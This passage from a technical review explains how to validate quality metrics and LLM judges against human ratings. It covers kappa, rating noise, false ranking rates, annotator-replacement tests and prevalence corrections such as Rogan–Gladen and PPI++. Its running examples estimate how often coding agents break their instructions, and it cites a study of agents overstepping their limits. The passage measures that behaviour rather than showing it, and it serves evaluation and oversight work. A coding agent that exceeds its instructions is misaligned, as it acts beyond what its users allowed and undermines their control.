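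| The same, plus a bias for each system (standard deviation 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The third correlation is so high because averaging 100 items divides independent errors by √100, or 10. A developer who saw only that correlation might use the metric to pick the better of two single outputs, where it is much less reliable.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a system's outputs. POLQA may have made this kind of error on the speech program that Kleijn and colleagues tested, since the altered timing affected every recording. With a bias of this size, testing a million items per system would raise the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.71. A larger test set also wouldn't fix the bias of an LLM judge that gives one chatbot higher scores for its style.

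The contest data show the effect of range clearly. Clips in the Tencent collection had average ratings from 1.00 to 5.00, while those in PSTN ranged from 1.74 to 4.29, with most much closer together. (The published correlations and errors imply standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.3.) These are the results for the 20 metrics:

| | Tencent | PSTN |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
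| RMSE after fitting | 0.28 to 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Outlier ratio | 42% to 70% | 15% to 23% |
| Average 95% confidence interval | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The metrics correlated far better with human ratings on Tencent than on PSTN, but their errors were generally larger on Tencent. One baseline had a correlation of 0.88 and a fitted RMSE of 0.55 on Tencent, compared with 0.36 and 0.29 on PSTN. The outlier ratios are also misleading. The best metric on Tencent had a higher outlier ratio than the worst one on PSTN, partly because Tencent's human ratings were more precise, so smaller errors counted as outliers. Yi and colleagues warn against comparing outlier ratios between collections for this reason.

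### The highest correlation a metric can reach

The worked example assumed that the human ratings were exact. In practice they contain noise, and no metric can predict it. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, calculated how well an imaginary metric that knew every item's true quality would agree with a real panel. If v is the average variance of people's ratings of the same item and n is the number of ratings per item, its expected results are:

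highest correlation = √(s² / (s² + v/n))

lowest RMSE = √(v/n)

The correlation formula is the same as in the worked example, except that the error is now in the human ratings. In 18 tests of speech, images and video, the variance v averaged 0.64 on the five-point scale. With eight ratings per item, the lowest RMSE is 0.28. The highest correlation is 0.96 if the standard deviation of quality across items is 1, but 0.73 if it is 0.3.

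For the 18 tests, the highest possible correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and the lowest possible RMSE from 0.12 to 0.51. All the tests covered the full range of quality, so the limits would be stricter in a comparison of similar systems. A metric can occasionally beat its limit by luck. If it does so consistently, its developers may have trained it on the same ratings, since a trained network can memorise the noise in those ratings.

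These limits matter for LLM judges because developers often test them against only a few ratings per item. If people rating text vary as much as people rating speech, three ratings per answer and a narrow range of quality would limit any judge to a correlation of about 0.54 with those ratings. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 might then be almost perfect, and the test could not distinguish it from a better one. Collecting more ratings per answer would raise the correlation more than switching to a new judge.

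### Comparing pairs of items

In *On the accuracy of objective image and video quality models*, Krasula, Fliegel and colleagues (2016) criticised the standard measures for ignoring the uncertainty in human ratings, depending on the range of quality, and needing a fitted curve that nobody applies when using the metric. They proposed testing the metric on pairs of items instead.

The analyst first divides the pairs into those that people rated significantly differently and those they did not. *Quality Assessment of DIBR-synthesized views* (2019), a review of metrics for artificially generated camera views, uses 95% as the threshold for this. The metric then faces two tests:

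1. **Different or similar:** Are its scores further apart for the pairs that people could tell apart?
2. **Better or worse:** For those pairs, does it give the better item the higher score?

The usual measure for the "different or similar" test is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "different" pair has a larger gap in scores than a randomly chosen "similar" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1. For the "better or worse" test, analysts can also report the percentage of correct choices.

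For example, 24 people rate clip A at 4.2, clip B at 4.0 and clip C at 3.0. With a panel this size, a difference has to be about 0.5 to be significant, so A and B count as similar and C is worse than both. A metric scores the clips 80, 85 and 60. It ranks B above A, the reverse of the panel's order, which reduces its Spearman correlation to 0.5. But it gets a perfect result on both of Krasula's tests, because the smallest gap in its scores is between A and B, and it scores C lowest. Since the panel didn't establish whether A or B was better, there is no reason to penalise the metric for the order it gives them.

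The method needs no fitted curve, and analysts can combine pairs from several collections because both items in a pair come from the same collection. The range of quality still affects the result somewhat, since a test with many terrible items has many easy pairs. A metric that ranks 98% of all pairs correctly may do much worse on pairs whose difference is barely significant. Choosing the worse item of a significantly different pair is a false ranking, which the next section covers in more detail.

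The main practical obstacle is missing data. *Subjective and Objective Quality-of-Experience Evaluation Study for Live Video Streaming* (2024) could not apply the method to several existing video collections because they didn't include the standard deviations of the ratings. Collections with a single human label per answer have the same limitation when used to evaluate LLM judges.

### Kappa and rare cases

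Many LLM judges give a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of a score. The simplest way to compare them with people is raw agreement, the share of items where the judge's label matches the human label. Raw agreement can be high even for a useless judge. If people label 90 of 100 answers "safe", a judge that labels every answer "safe" agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

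κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the human and the judge use each label. The human labels 90% of items "safe" and the judge labels 100% "safe", so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, as it should be for a judge that cannot distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. A judge that found five of the ten unsafe answers and raised no false alarms would have only slightly higher agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.64.

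Kappa becomes unstable when one category is very rare. Suppose people find two violations in 100 transcripts, and a judge also flags two:

| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The judge flags two other transcripts | 96% | −0.02 |
| The judge flags one correctly and one wrongly | 98% | 0.49 |

When violations are rare, a single transcript can move a judge's kappa from near zero to a moderate value. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which studies coding agents that overstep their instructions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for one type of task but about −0.01 and −0.02 in two other comparisons. The paper attributes most of the low values to the rarity of violations and notes that raw agreement was high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a similar case for ratings of legal summaries, where 78.6% of ratings matched exactly and the rest differed by one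 point, but kappa was −0.11.

The rarity of violations explains why kappa is so low, but doesn't show that the judge works. The judge missed every violation in the first row of the table, so the misleading figure there is the 96% agreement, not the low kappa. The test has too few violations to show whether the judge would find the next one. The solution is to collect more violations, for instance by adding transcripts likely to contain them, and to report separately how many the judge found.

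### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers, including leading models of April 2026. They made 118 test runs with about 541,000 judgments in total. They used three benchmarks, all of which ask the judge to choose between two answers:

- **MT-Bench** has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with expert human preferences, and allows ties.
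- **JudgeBench** has 350 items, including mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct.
- **RewardBench** has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, averaging 38.6. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones, and recommend kappa as the main figure.

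On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of about 85% for a judge with a kappa of 0.48. The correction for chance explains only part of this gap. They put chance agreement at about one third, so a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of 0.48 × ⅔ + ⅓, or about 65%. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, about 20 points of the gap come from the treatment of ties and 17 from the correction for chance. To interpret an agreement rate on MT-Bench, readers need to know which comparisons were counted.

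The gap between agreement and kappa also depends on how accurate the judge is. When there are two labels, and the judge and the humans each use both equally often, kappa equals 2 × agreement − 1, so the gap equals the judge's error rate. The results on JudgeBench roughly fit this. The gap was 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 96% of the time, and 38 points for Mixtral 8x22B, which was right 66% of the time.

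An oversight in the set-up can make kappa meaningless. RewardBench's standard loading program, for example, always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label never changes. Every judge's agreement then equals its chance agreement, and even a good judge gets a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the answers.

The ranking of the judges varied a lot between benchmarks. These are the kappas of seven of them, with their ranks out of 21:

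| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
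| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (the figure in the paper's abstract is 14).

Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, and by a rough calculation each kappa has a standard error of about 0.015, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little. Llama's fall is too large to be chance. On JudgeBench it chose the correct answer 66% of the time, compared with 96% for the best judge. MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether it can recognise a correct answer, so a judge can be good at one and poor at the other. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step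 reasoning where they could, which may have lowered some scores on the mathematics and coding items.

Some judges gave consistent answers but still favored one position. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 when it repeated the same comparisons, the highest of the judges tested for this, but it also had the strongest position bias. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from that. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict with the order in 8% of cases on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench, so a check on easy comparisons can miss the problem. Preference for longer answers, a common concern about earlier judges, was negligible in all 21 judges under the single prompt tested.

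Before anyone uses an LLM judge, Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, testing each pair in both orders, repeating the test at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness. If the judge is very consistent, they advise checking it for position bias before calling it reliable.

### What to report for an LLM judge

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five common agreement statistics are the same number for yes/no verdicts: the Pearson and Spearman correlations, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Ranking a list of zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers, which doesn't change the correlation. Researchers often present several agreement statistics together as though each supported the others, but for yes/no verdicts, reporting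 more than one of these five adds no evidence. The five do differ for scores from 1 to 5, where reporting more than one can be useful.

Kappa adds some information to phi, because it equals phi if the judge and the humans say "yes" equally often and is closer to zero otherwise. The difference can be small, though. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, people say "yes" to 50 of 100 items and the judge says "yes" to 60, but kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. Comparing 50 with 60 directly shows much more clearly that the judge is lenient.

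Neither kappa nor any of the five shows which kind of mistake a judge makes more often. The judge in that example wrongly accepts 20 items and wrongly rejects 10. If it wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 20, kappa would still be 0.400, but the judge would be too strict. In a safety filter, this change would mean blocking more harmless answers and letting fewer harmful ones through.

Judges that may answer "cannot assess" raise another problem. Rao and Callison-Burch work through a set of 100 items with some such answers from both the judge and the humans:

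| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these items out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "no" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third category | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

A review of 24 papers on LLM evaluators found that authors rarely state their choices about how to measure agreement. When a rubric has several criteria, they must also choose whether to average the agreement scores across criteria or pool all the decisions. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one, averaging gives 0.55, but pooling gives about 0.85 because most decisions concern the common criterion. The pooled figure would hide how poorly the judge detects rare violations.

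Their checklist has eleven points:

1. State what the judge produces: yes/no verdicts, choices between pairs, graded scores, continuous scores, or categories that include "cannot assess".
2. For yes/no verdicts, report only one of the five identical statistics.
3. Report kappa alongside raw agreement.
4. Give the counts of correct and incorrect "yes" and "no" verdicts, or at least the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right and the share of true cases it finds.
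5. If every label for a criterion is the same, give the counts and mark the correlation as not applicable.
6. State how each figure treats ties, invalid answers and "cannot assess".
7. Report how often these occur.
8. If some items are left out, give the share that remains next to the result.
9. With three or more categories, state how serious each kind of disagreement is.
10. State whether the figure pools all decisions, averages over criteria, or uses one overall verdict per item.
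11. For a panel of judges, report one measure of their agreement with one another and each judge's own counts.

The counts in point 4 are the most valuable because readers can use them to calculate raw agreement, kappa and phi. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the checklist assumes the human labels are reliable, which is doubtful for many of the subjective tasks that people give to LLM judges.

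## Turning agreement into error rates and corrected results

A developer who uses a metric to choose between two video encoders needs to know how often it will score the worse one higher. Someone who uses an imperfect LLM judge to measure violations needs to estimate the true rate from the rate the judge reports. Both tasks require counts of particular kinds of error, which a correlation or a kappa doesn't provide.

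### Correct and false decisions about pairs

ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), or BT.1676, starts with pairs of clips. For each pair, either people rate one clip significantly higher or their ratings show no significant difference. The analyst sorts the metric's scores in the same way, counting any difference below a chosen threshold as a tie. This gives nine combinations:

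| | People: A better | People: no significant difference | People: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: A better | Correct ranking | False distinction | **False ranking** |
| Metric: tie | False tie | Correct tie | False tie |
| Metric: B better | **False ranking** | False distinction | Correct ranking |

ITU calls a false distinction a "false differentiation" and considers false ranking the worst of the three errors. A false ranking leads the developer to buy the worse encoder. A false distinction may lead to paying more for an encoder whose video looks no better, and a false tie means missing a real improvement. A second ITU recommendation, J.149, *Method for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of Video Quality Metrics (VQM)* (2004), uses the same scheme and is still in force.

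Raising the threshold reduces false rankings and false distinctions but produces more false ties. In ITU's example, a very high threshold turns every pair into a tie, which is correct only for the 48% of pairs that people could not tell apart. ITU suggests choosing the threshold that gives the most correct decisions or, if some errors are more serious than others, the one that minimises the total error weighted by seriousness.

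BT.1676 also defines a metric's resolving power, the smallest change in score that reliably corresponds to a difference people can see. *Accuracy and Cross-Calibration of Video Quality Metrics* (Brill et al., 2004) proposed it because correlations don't fully account for variation between viewers. The method produced such large thresholds that even the best metrics seemed nearly useless, and industry rejected it. One of its flaws was that it assumed tests with people are perfect.

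### How often laboratories contradict each other

In *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons* (2023), Pinson measured how often two laboratories reach different conclusions when they run the same test. The study includes 88 such comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of items, Pinson applied a significance test to each laboratory's ratings and checked whether the two conclusions matched.

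On average, the laboratories reached opposite conclusions for only 0.15% of pairs, each finding a different item significantly better. Pinson treats a rate above 0.31% as unusual enough to investigate. A rate above 1% indicates that the laboratories differed in their method, equipment, procedure or participants. Only one of the 88 comparisons exceeded 1%, at 1.82%. Viewers in that test wrote their scores on paper and sometimes mixed up the two clips, and the laboratories also carried out the method differently.

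Much more often, one laboratory found a significant difference and the other found none. This happened for up to 31% of pairs in tests with a wide range of quality. A second laboratory will therefore often fail to confirm a difference but almost never reverse it.

Changing the rating method had a larger effect than changing the laboratory. Seven of 22 comparisons between rating methods exceeded 1%, including two in which emergency workers rated videos on the five-point scale and then said whether the quality was acceptable for their work. In 12 comparisons, Pinson found no evidence that experts and ordinary viewers ranked items differently, but experts sometimes noticed more differences. For two collections of medical and noise-reduced video, experts judged 20% to 40% fewer pairs to be equivalent.

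### How many people a metric is worth

Companies often skip formal tests and ask one or two engineers to look at the clips. Pinson estimated the error rate of this practice from VQEG's first television tests, in which four laboratories had rated each set of clips. The simulation drew 24 people at random from three laboratories to represent the formal test panel, and a few people from the fourth to represent the engineers. Whichever clip the engineers rated better on average counted as the better one, however small the difference.

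| Informal panel | Typical false ranking rate |
|---|---|
| One person | 10% to 13% |
| Two people | 8% to 10% |
| Three people | 6% to 8% |

These figures are shares of all pairs, including those where the formal test found no significant difference. In the set with the narrowest range of quality, the formal test confirmed 36% of one person's choices and contradicted about 12%. The other 52% were false distinctions. Among pairs with a significant difference, one person chose the worse clip about a quarter of the time (12% out of 48%). Results varied greatly between people, with a worst case of around 30% of all pairs.

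The same calculation gives a false ranking rate for a metric, which Pinson then converts into a number of people. A metric with a rate of 9%, for example, is equivalent to two people. The scale stops at nine people because the rates for nine and 12 people differ by only half a percentage point.

Pinson applied this to eight metrics from a later VQEG test, using 13 collections of video with about 174,000 pairs in total. Two had false ranking rates of 19% and 22%, so they were less accurate than a typical single viewer. Their names are not public, because VQEG's agreement with the participants allowed only anonymous use of the data.

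A metric that matches two people on average may do much worse for a particular encoder. Viewers' errors are mostly random, so asking more viewers reduces them, but a metric that misjudges one kind of damage will misjudge it in every clip where it occurs. Pinson observed that metrics' errors do form clumps and extreme outliers. Pinson also warned against using the number of people to choose between metrics, since a tiny change in the false ranking rate can move a metric from one category to the next.

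### How large a difference in score should count

Many of these errors come from treating every difference in score as real. Pinson therefore calculates a confidence interval for the metric, the difference in score below which users should assume a tie. The analyst raises this threshold until false rankings and false distinctions together fall to 16.5% of pairs. That limit, which comes from the laboratory comparisons, allows 1% for contradictions and 15.5% for false distinctions. The 15.5% is half of the 31% of pairs that a second laboratory might not confirm.

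The limit applies only to the total, so a metric could have 10% false rankings and 6.5% false distinctions and still meet it. Pinson accepts this because a strict 1% limit on false rankings would make the interval too wide for most uses.

A metric could also meet the limit by declaring nearly everything a tie. To prevent this, Pinson adds a second condition, with both rates written as fractions:

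√(correct rankings) + 1.2 × (correct ties) ≥ 0.91

Suppose a metric gets 36% correct rankings and 30% correct ties. The result is 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96, so its decisions are about as good as a second laboratory's. With 20% correct rankings and the same share of correct ties, the result is 0.81 and the metric fails.

Developers could calculate false ranking rates for LLM judges too, but most existing collections of human preferences have too few votes on each pair of answers. A vote of five to none is not significant at the usual 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Each pair therefore needs at least six votes, and if there are only six, they must be unanimous.

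### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a question similar to Pinson's, but with a yes/no answer. Their test checks whether a judge represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items, and has six steps:

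1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how closely the excluded person's label matches them. For categories, this is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
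4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because people cost more than the judge. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
6. Approve the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The judge and the excluded person are compared with the same group. This avoids a problem from the section on human ratings, where a judge compared with a majority looked better than individual people compared with each other.

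The outcome can depend on the allowance, ε, even when the labels are the same. Suppose the judge matches the group better on 25 of 100 items, the excluded person does on 20, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, their shares are 80% and 75%. The judge's lead is not significant with ε = 0 (p = 0.23), but it is with ε = 0.1 (p = 0.014).

A large allowance is especially risky when one label is rare. Imagine that three annotators agree on every item and find violations in five of 100 transcripts. A judge that never flags anything does at least as well as the excluded annotator on 95% of items, while the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With an allowance of ε = 0.1, the judge's share only has to exceed 90%, which it does significantly (p = 0.012). The result is the same whichever annotator is excluded, so a judge that detects no violations passes the basic test against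 all three. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a judge of rare behaviour should use.

The test was run on six language models and ten collections of human labels, including SummEval and MT-Bench. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models, passing the test on eight of the ten collections. Adding examples to the prompt helped on most collections, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several answers did not help in the same way. These models are now old, so the procedure is more useful than their scores.

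### Correcting a reported rate

A judge that passes may still give a misleading total. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding agent breaks its instructions, and the true rate is 2%. The judge's sensitivity, the share of violations that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. For 10,000 transcripts, the expected results are:

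| | Transcripts | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 180 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The judge flags 6.7% of transcripts, more than three times the true violation rate, and only 27% of the flagged transcripts contain a violation. Most flags are false because harmless transcripts outnumber violations 49 to 1.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate and gave a correction. The reported rate is a mixture of correct and false flags:

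reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. The formula corrects only the total, so someone still has to read the 670 flagged transcripts to find the real violations.

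*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula for LLM judges. It shows that a judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above it. For the judge in the example, this threshold is one third. If a new training method reduced violations from 60% to 2%, the judge's raw rate would fall from 56% to 6.7%, which understates the improvement.

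### Uncertainty about the judge's errors

The correction was exact because the example assumed that the developer knew the judge's error rates. In practice, people label a sample of transcripts and the developer estimates the rates from it. Suppose the sample has 100 harmless transcripts and the judge leaves 95 of them unflagged. That result is consistent with a true specificity anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98. If the reported rate is still 6.7% and we treat the sensitivity as known, the corrected rate changes as follows:

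| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5.3% |
| 0.97 | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.933 | 0% |
| 0.89 | −5.4% |

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 5%. A negative rate is impossible. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal disease surveys, treats a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Running the judge on a million more transcripts would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

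Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test data and the labelled sample. They tested it in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's errors almost never did, except at the few true rates where those errors cancelled out.

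They also show how to divide a labelling budget between the two kinds of item. For the coding agent, their rule is to label about ten harmless transcripts for every violation, because false flags cause most of the uncertainty.

Using the labels to correct the judge may be worse than using them alone. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, when the labelled sample is large and random and the supply of test items is unlimited. The corrected estimate is more precise only if:

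true rate × (1 − true rate) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The judge needs a q of about 0.85 when the true rate is 50%, and more than 0.98 when it is 2%. Few judges are that accurate, so a developer who uses this formula for rare behaviour would often do better to ignore the judge and report the rate in the human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels differently. It starts with the rate that the judge reports on the test data and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample:

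corrected rate = judge's rate on test data − (judge's rate on labelled sample − human rate on labelled sample)

Suppose people label 1,000 random transcripts and find violations in 2.5%, while the judge flags 7.5% of the same transcripts. The judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high. If the judge flags 6.7% of the unlabelled transcripts, the corrected rate is 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts with the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

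corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on test data − judge's rate on labelled sample)

The analyst chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. A λ of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and a λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For the coding agent, the best λ is about 0.27, so the estimate is 2.5% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 7.5%), or about 2.3%. The correction lowers the estimate because the judge flagged slightly more of the labelled transcripts than of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample contained slightly too many violations.

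Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large random samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for yes/no labels. Their variance formulas also show what this means for the coding agent. These are the approximate numbers of random transcripts that people must label to estimate the 2% rate to within one percentage point, given unlimited judge verdicts:

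| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,600 |
| PPI | 1,900 |
| Human labels alone | 750 |
| PPI++ | 580 |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and it reduces the number of labels needed by less than a quarter. The Rogan–Gladen formula does so poorly because it doesn't use the most direct evidence, the rate of violations that people found in a random sample.

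Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 trials, they treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The raw judge's 90% confidence intervals contained the true win rate anywhere from 0% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the judge and the rival. The corrected intervals had these properties:

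| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 or more points wide contains the true win rate only because it covers almost every possible value. PPI++ is clearly the best of the corrections, but each labelled sample had only 41 to 49 votes. By a rough calculation, those votes alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges added little or nothing. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance and 2 is perfect.

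### When the labelled sample differs from the test data

PPI++ requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the test data, but developers often have good reasons to choose them differently. Violations are rare in many alignment tests, so a random sample contains few of them, and a developer may add transcripts that are likely to contain violations.

Suppose half of the labelled transcripts are violations. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.95, so it flags 47.5% of the sample, and it again flags 6.7% of the test data. Because the judge's rate on the labelled sample is 2.5 points too low, PPI wrongly raises the test estimate to 9.2%. PPI++ gives about 15%, using the λ of 0.85 that would be best for such a sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 2%.

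Lee and colleagues explain the difference by what each method assumes to be the same in both sets of data:

| Method | What must be the same | If only the share of violations differs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The share of violations | Biased |
| PPI | The judge's average error | Biased |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | Still valid |

In the simulations, the true rate in the test data was 50% and the rate in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased across that range.

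A developer can get the benefits of both approaches by recording how likely each transcript was to be selected. Chen and colleagues outline an extension of their method that gives more weight to items with a lower chance of selection. For the 10,000 transcripts above, people could label all 670 that the judge flagged and a random 500 of the 9,330 that it didn't. They would find the 180 flagged violations and expect to find one more among the 500, which would represent about 19 in the unflagged group. The estimated total would be 199 violations, or 2.0%. Finding none among the 500 would give 1.8% and finding three would give 2.4%, a much narrower range than the earlier methods give for a similar number of labels. This is probably the best use of a judge for rare behaviour, since it directs people to the transcripts where their labels are most informative.

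The Rogan–Gladen formula will give too low a rate if the labelled violations are blatant and those in the test data are subtle, because the judge's sensitivity will be lower on the test data. Comparisons between models can also be wrong, because a judge may be less accurate on one model's answers. Suppose two agents both break their instructions 2% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.93 for the second. The judge's uncorrected rates would be 6.7% and 8.7%. A developer who measured the judge's error rates only on the first agent would correct these to 2.0% and 4.3%, and wrongly conclude that the second agent breaks its instructions about twice as often.

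Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
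|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's raw scores favoured the wrong model, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake far larger. To detect such cases, Fiedler uses Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. PPI++ gave the correct ranking but overestimated the better model's lead so much that the confidence interval excluded the true value.

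Similar values of J don't guarantee a sound comparison either. On mathematics questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and their difference in J could have been due to chance. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. PPI++ estimated the difference at −0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

Fiedler recommends labelling a separate sample for each model and reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals alongside any corrected result. If J is low or differs between the models, the researcher should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

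## Testing on unseen data against a simple baseline

Developers' tests of their own metrics can give results that nobody else can repeat. Pinson (2023), in *Why No Reference Metrics for Image and Video Quality Lack Accuracy*, reviewed 26 independent evaluations of no-reference metrics and tested 32 metrics on six collections of images and six of video. The review is the source of the gap mentioned earlier, in which the best independently measured correlation (0.63) was below the worst one developers claimed (0.66). Pinson concluded that none of the metrics was accurate enough for industry to use.

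Some of this gap probably comes from narrow testing. *Open Software Framework for Collaborative Development* reports that researchers typically train a no-reference metric on three or fewer collections. Many also concentrate on JPEG compression, blur and white noise, and their metrics do much worse on ordinary people's photographs and videos. But some published results were wrong even for the collections the developers used.

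### How test answers leak into training

A trained metric learns from images that people have rated, so a fair test needs images it was not trained on. In *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2020) rebuilt five published metrics whose results were far better than those of the rest of the field. They concluded that information from the test data had leaked into the training of four of them.

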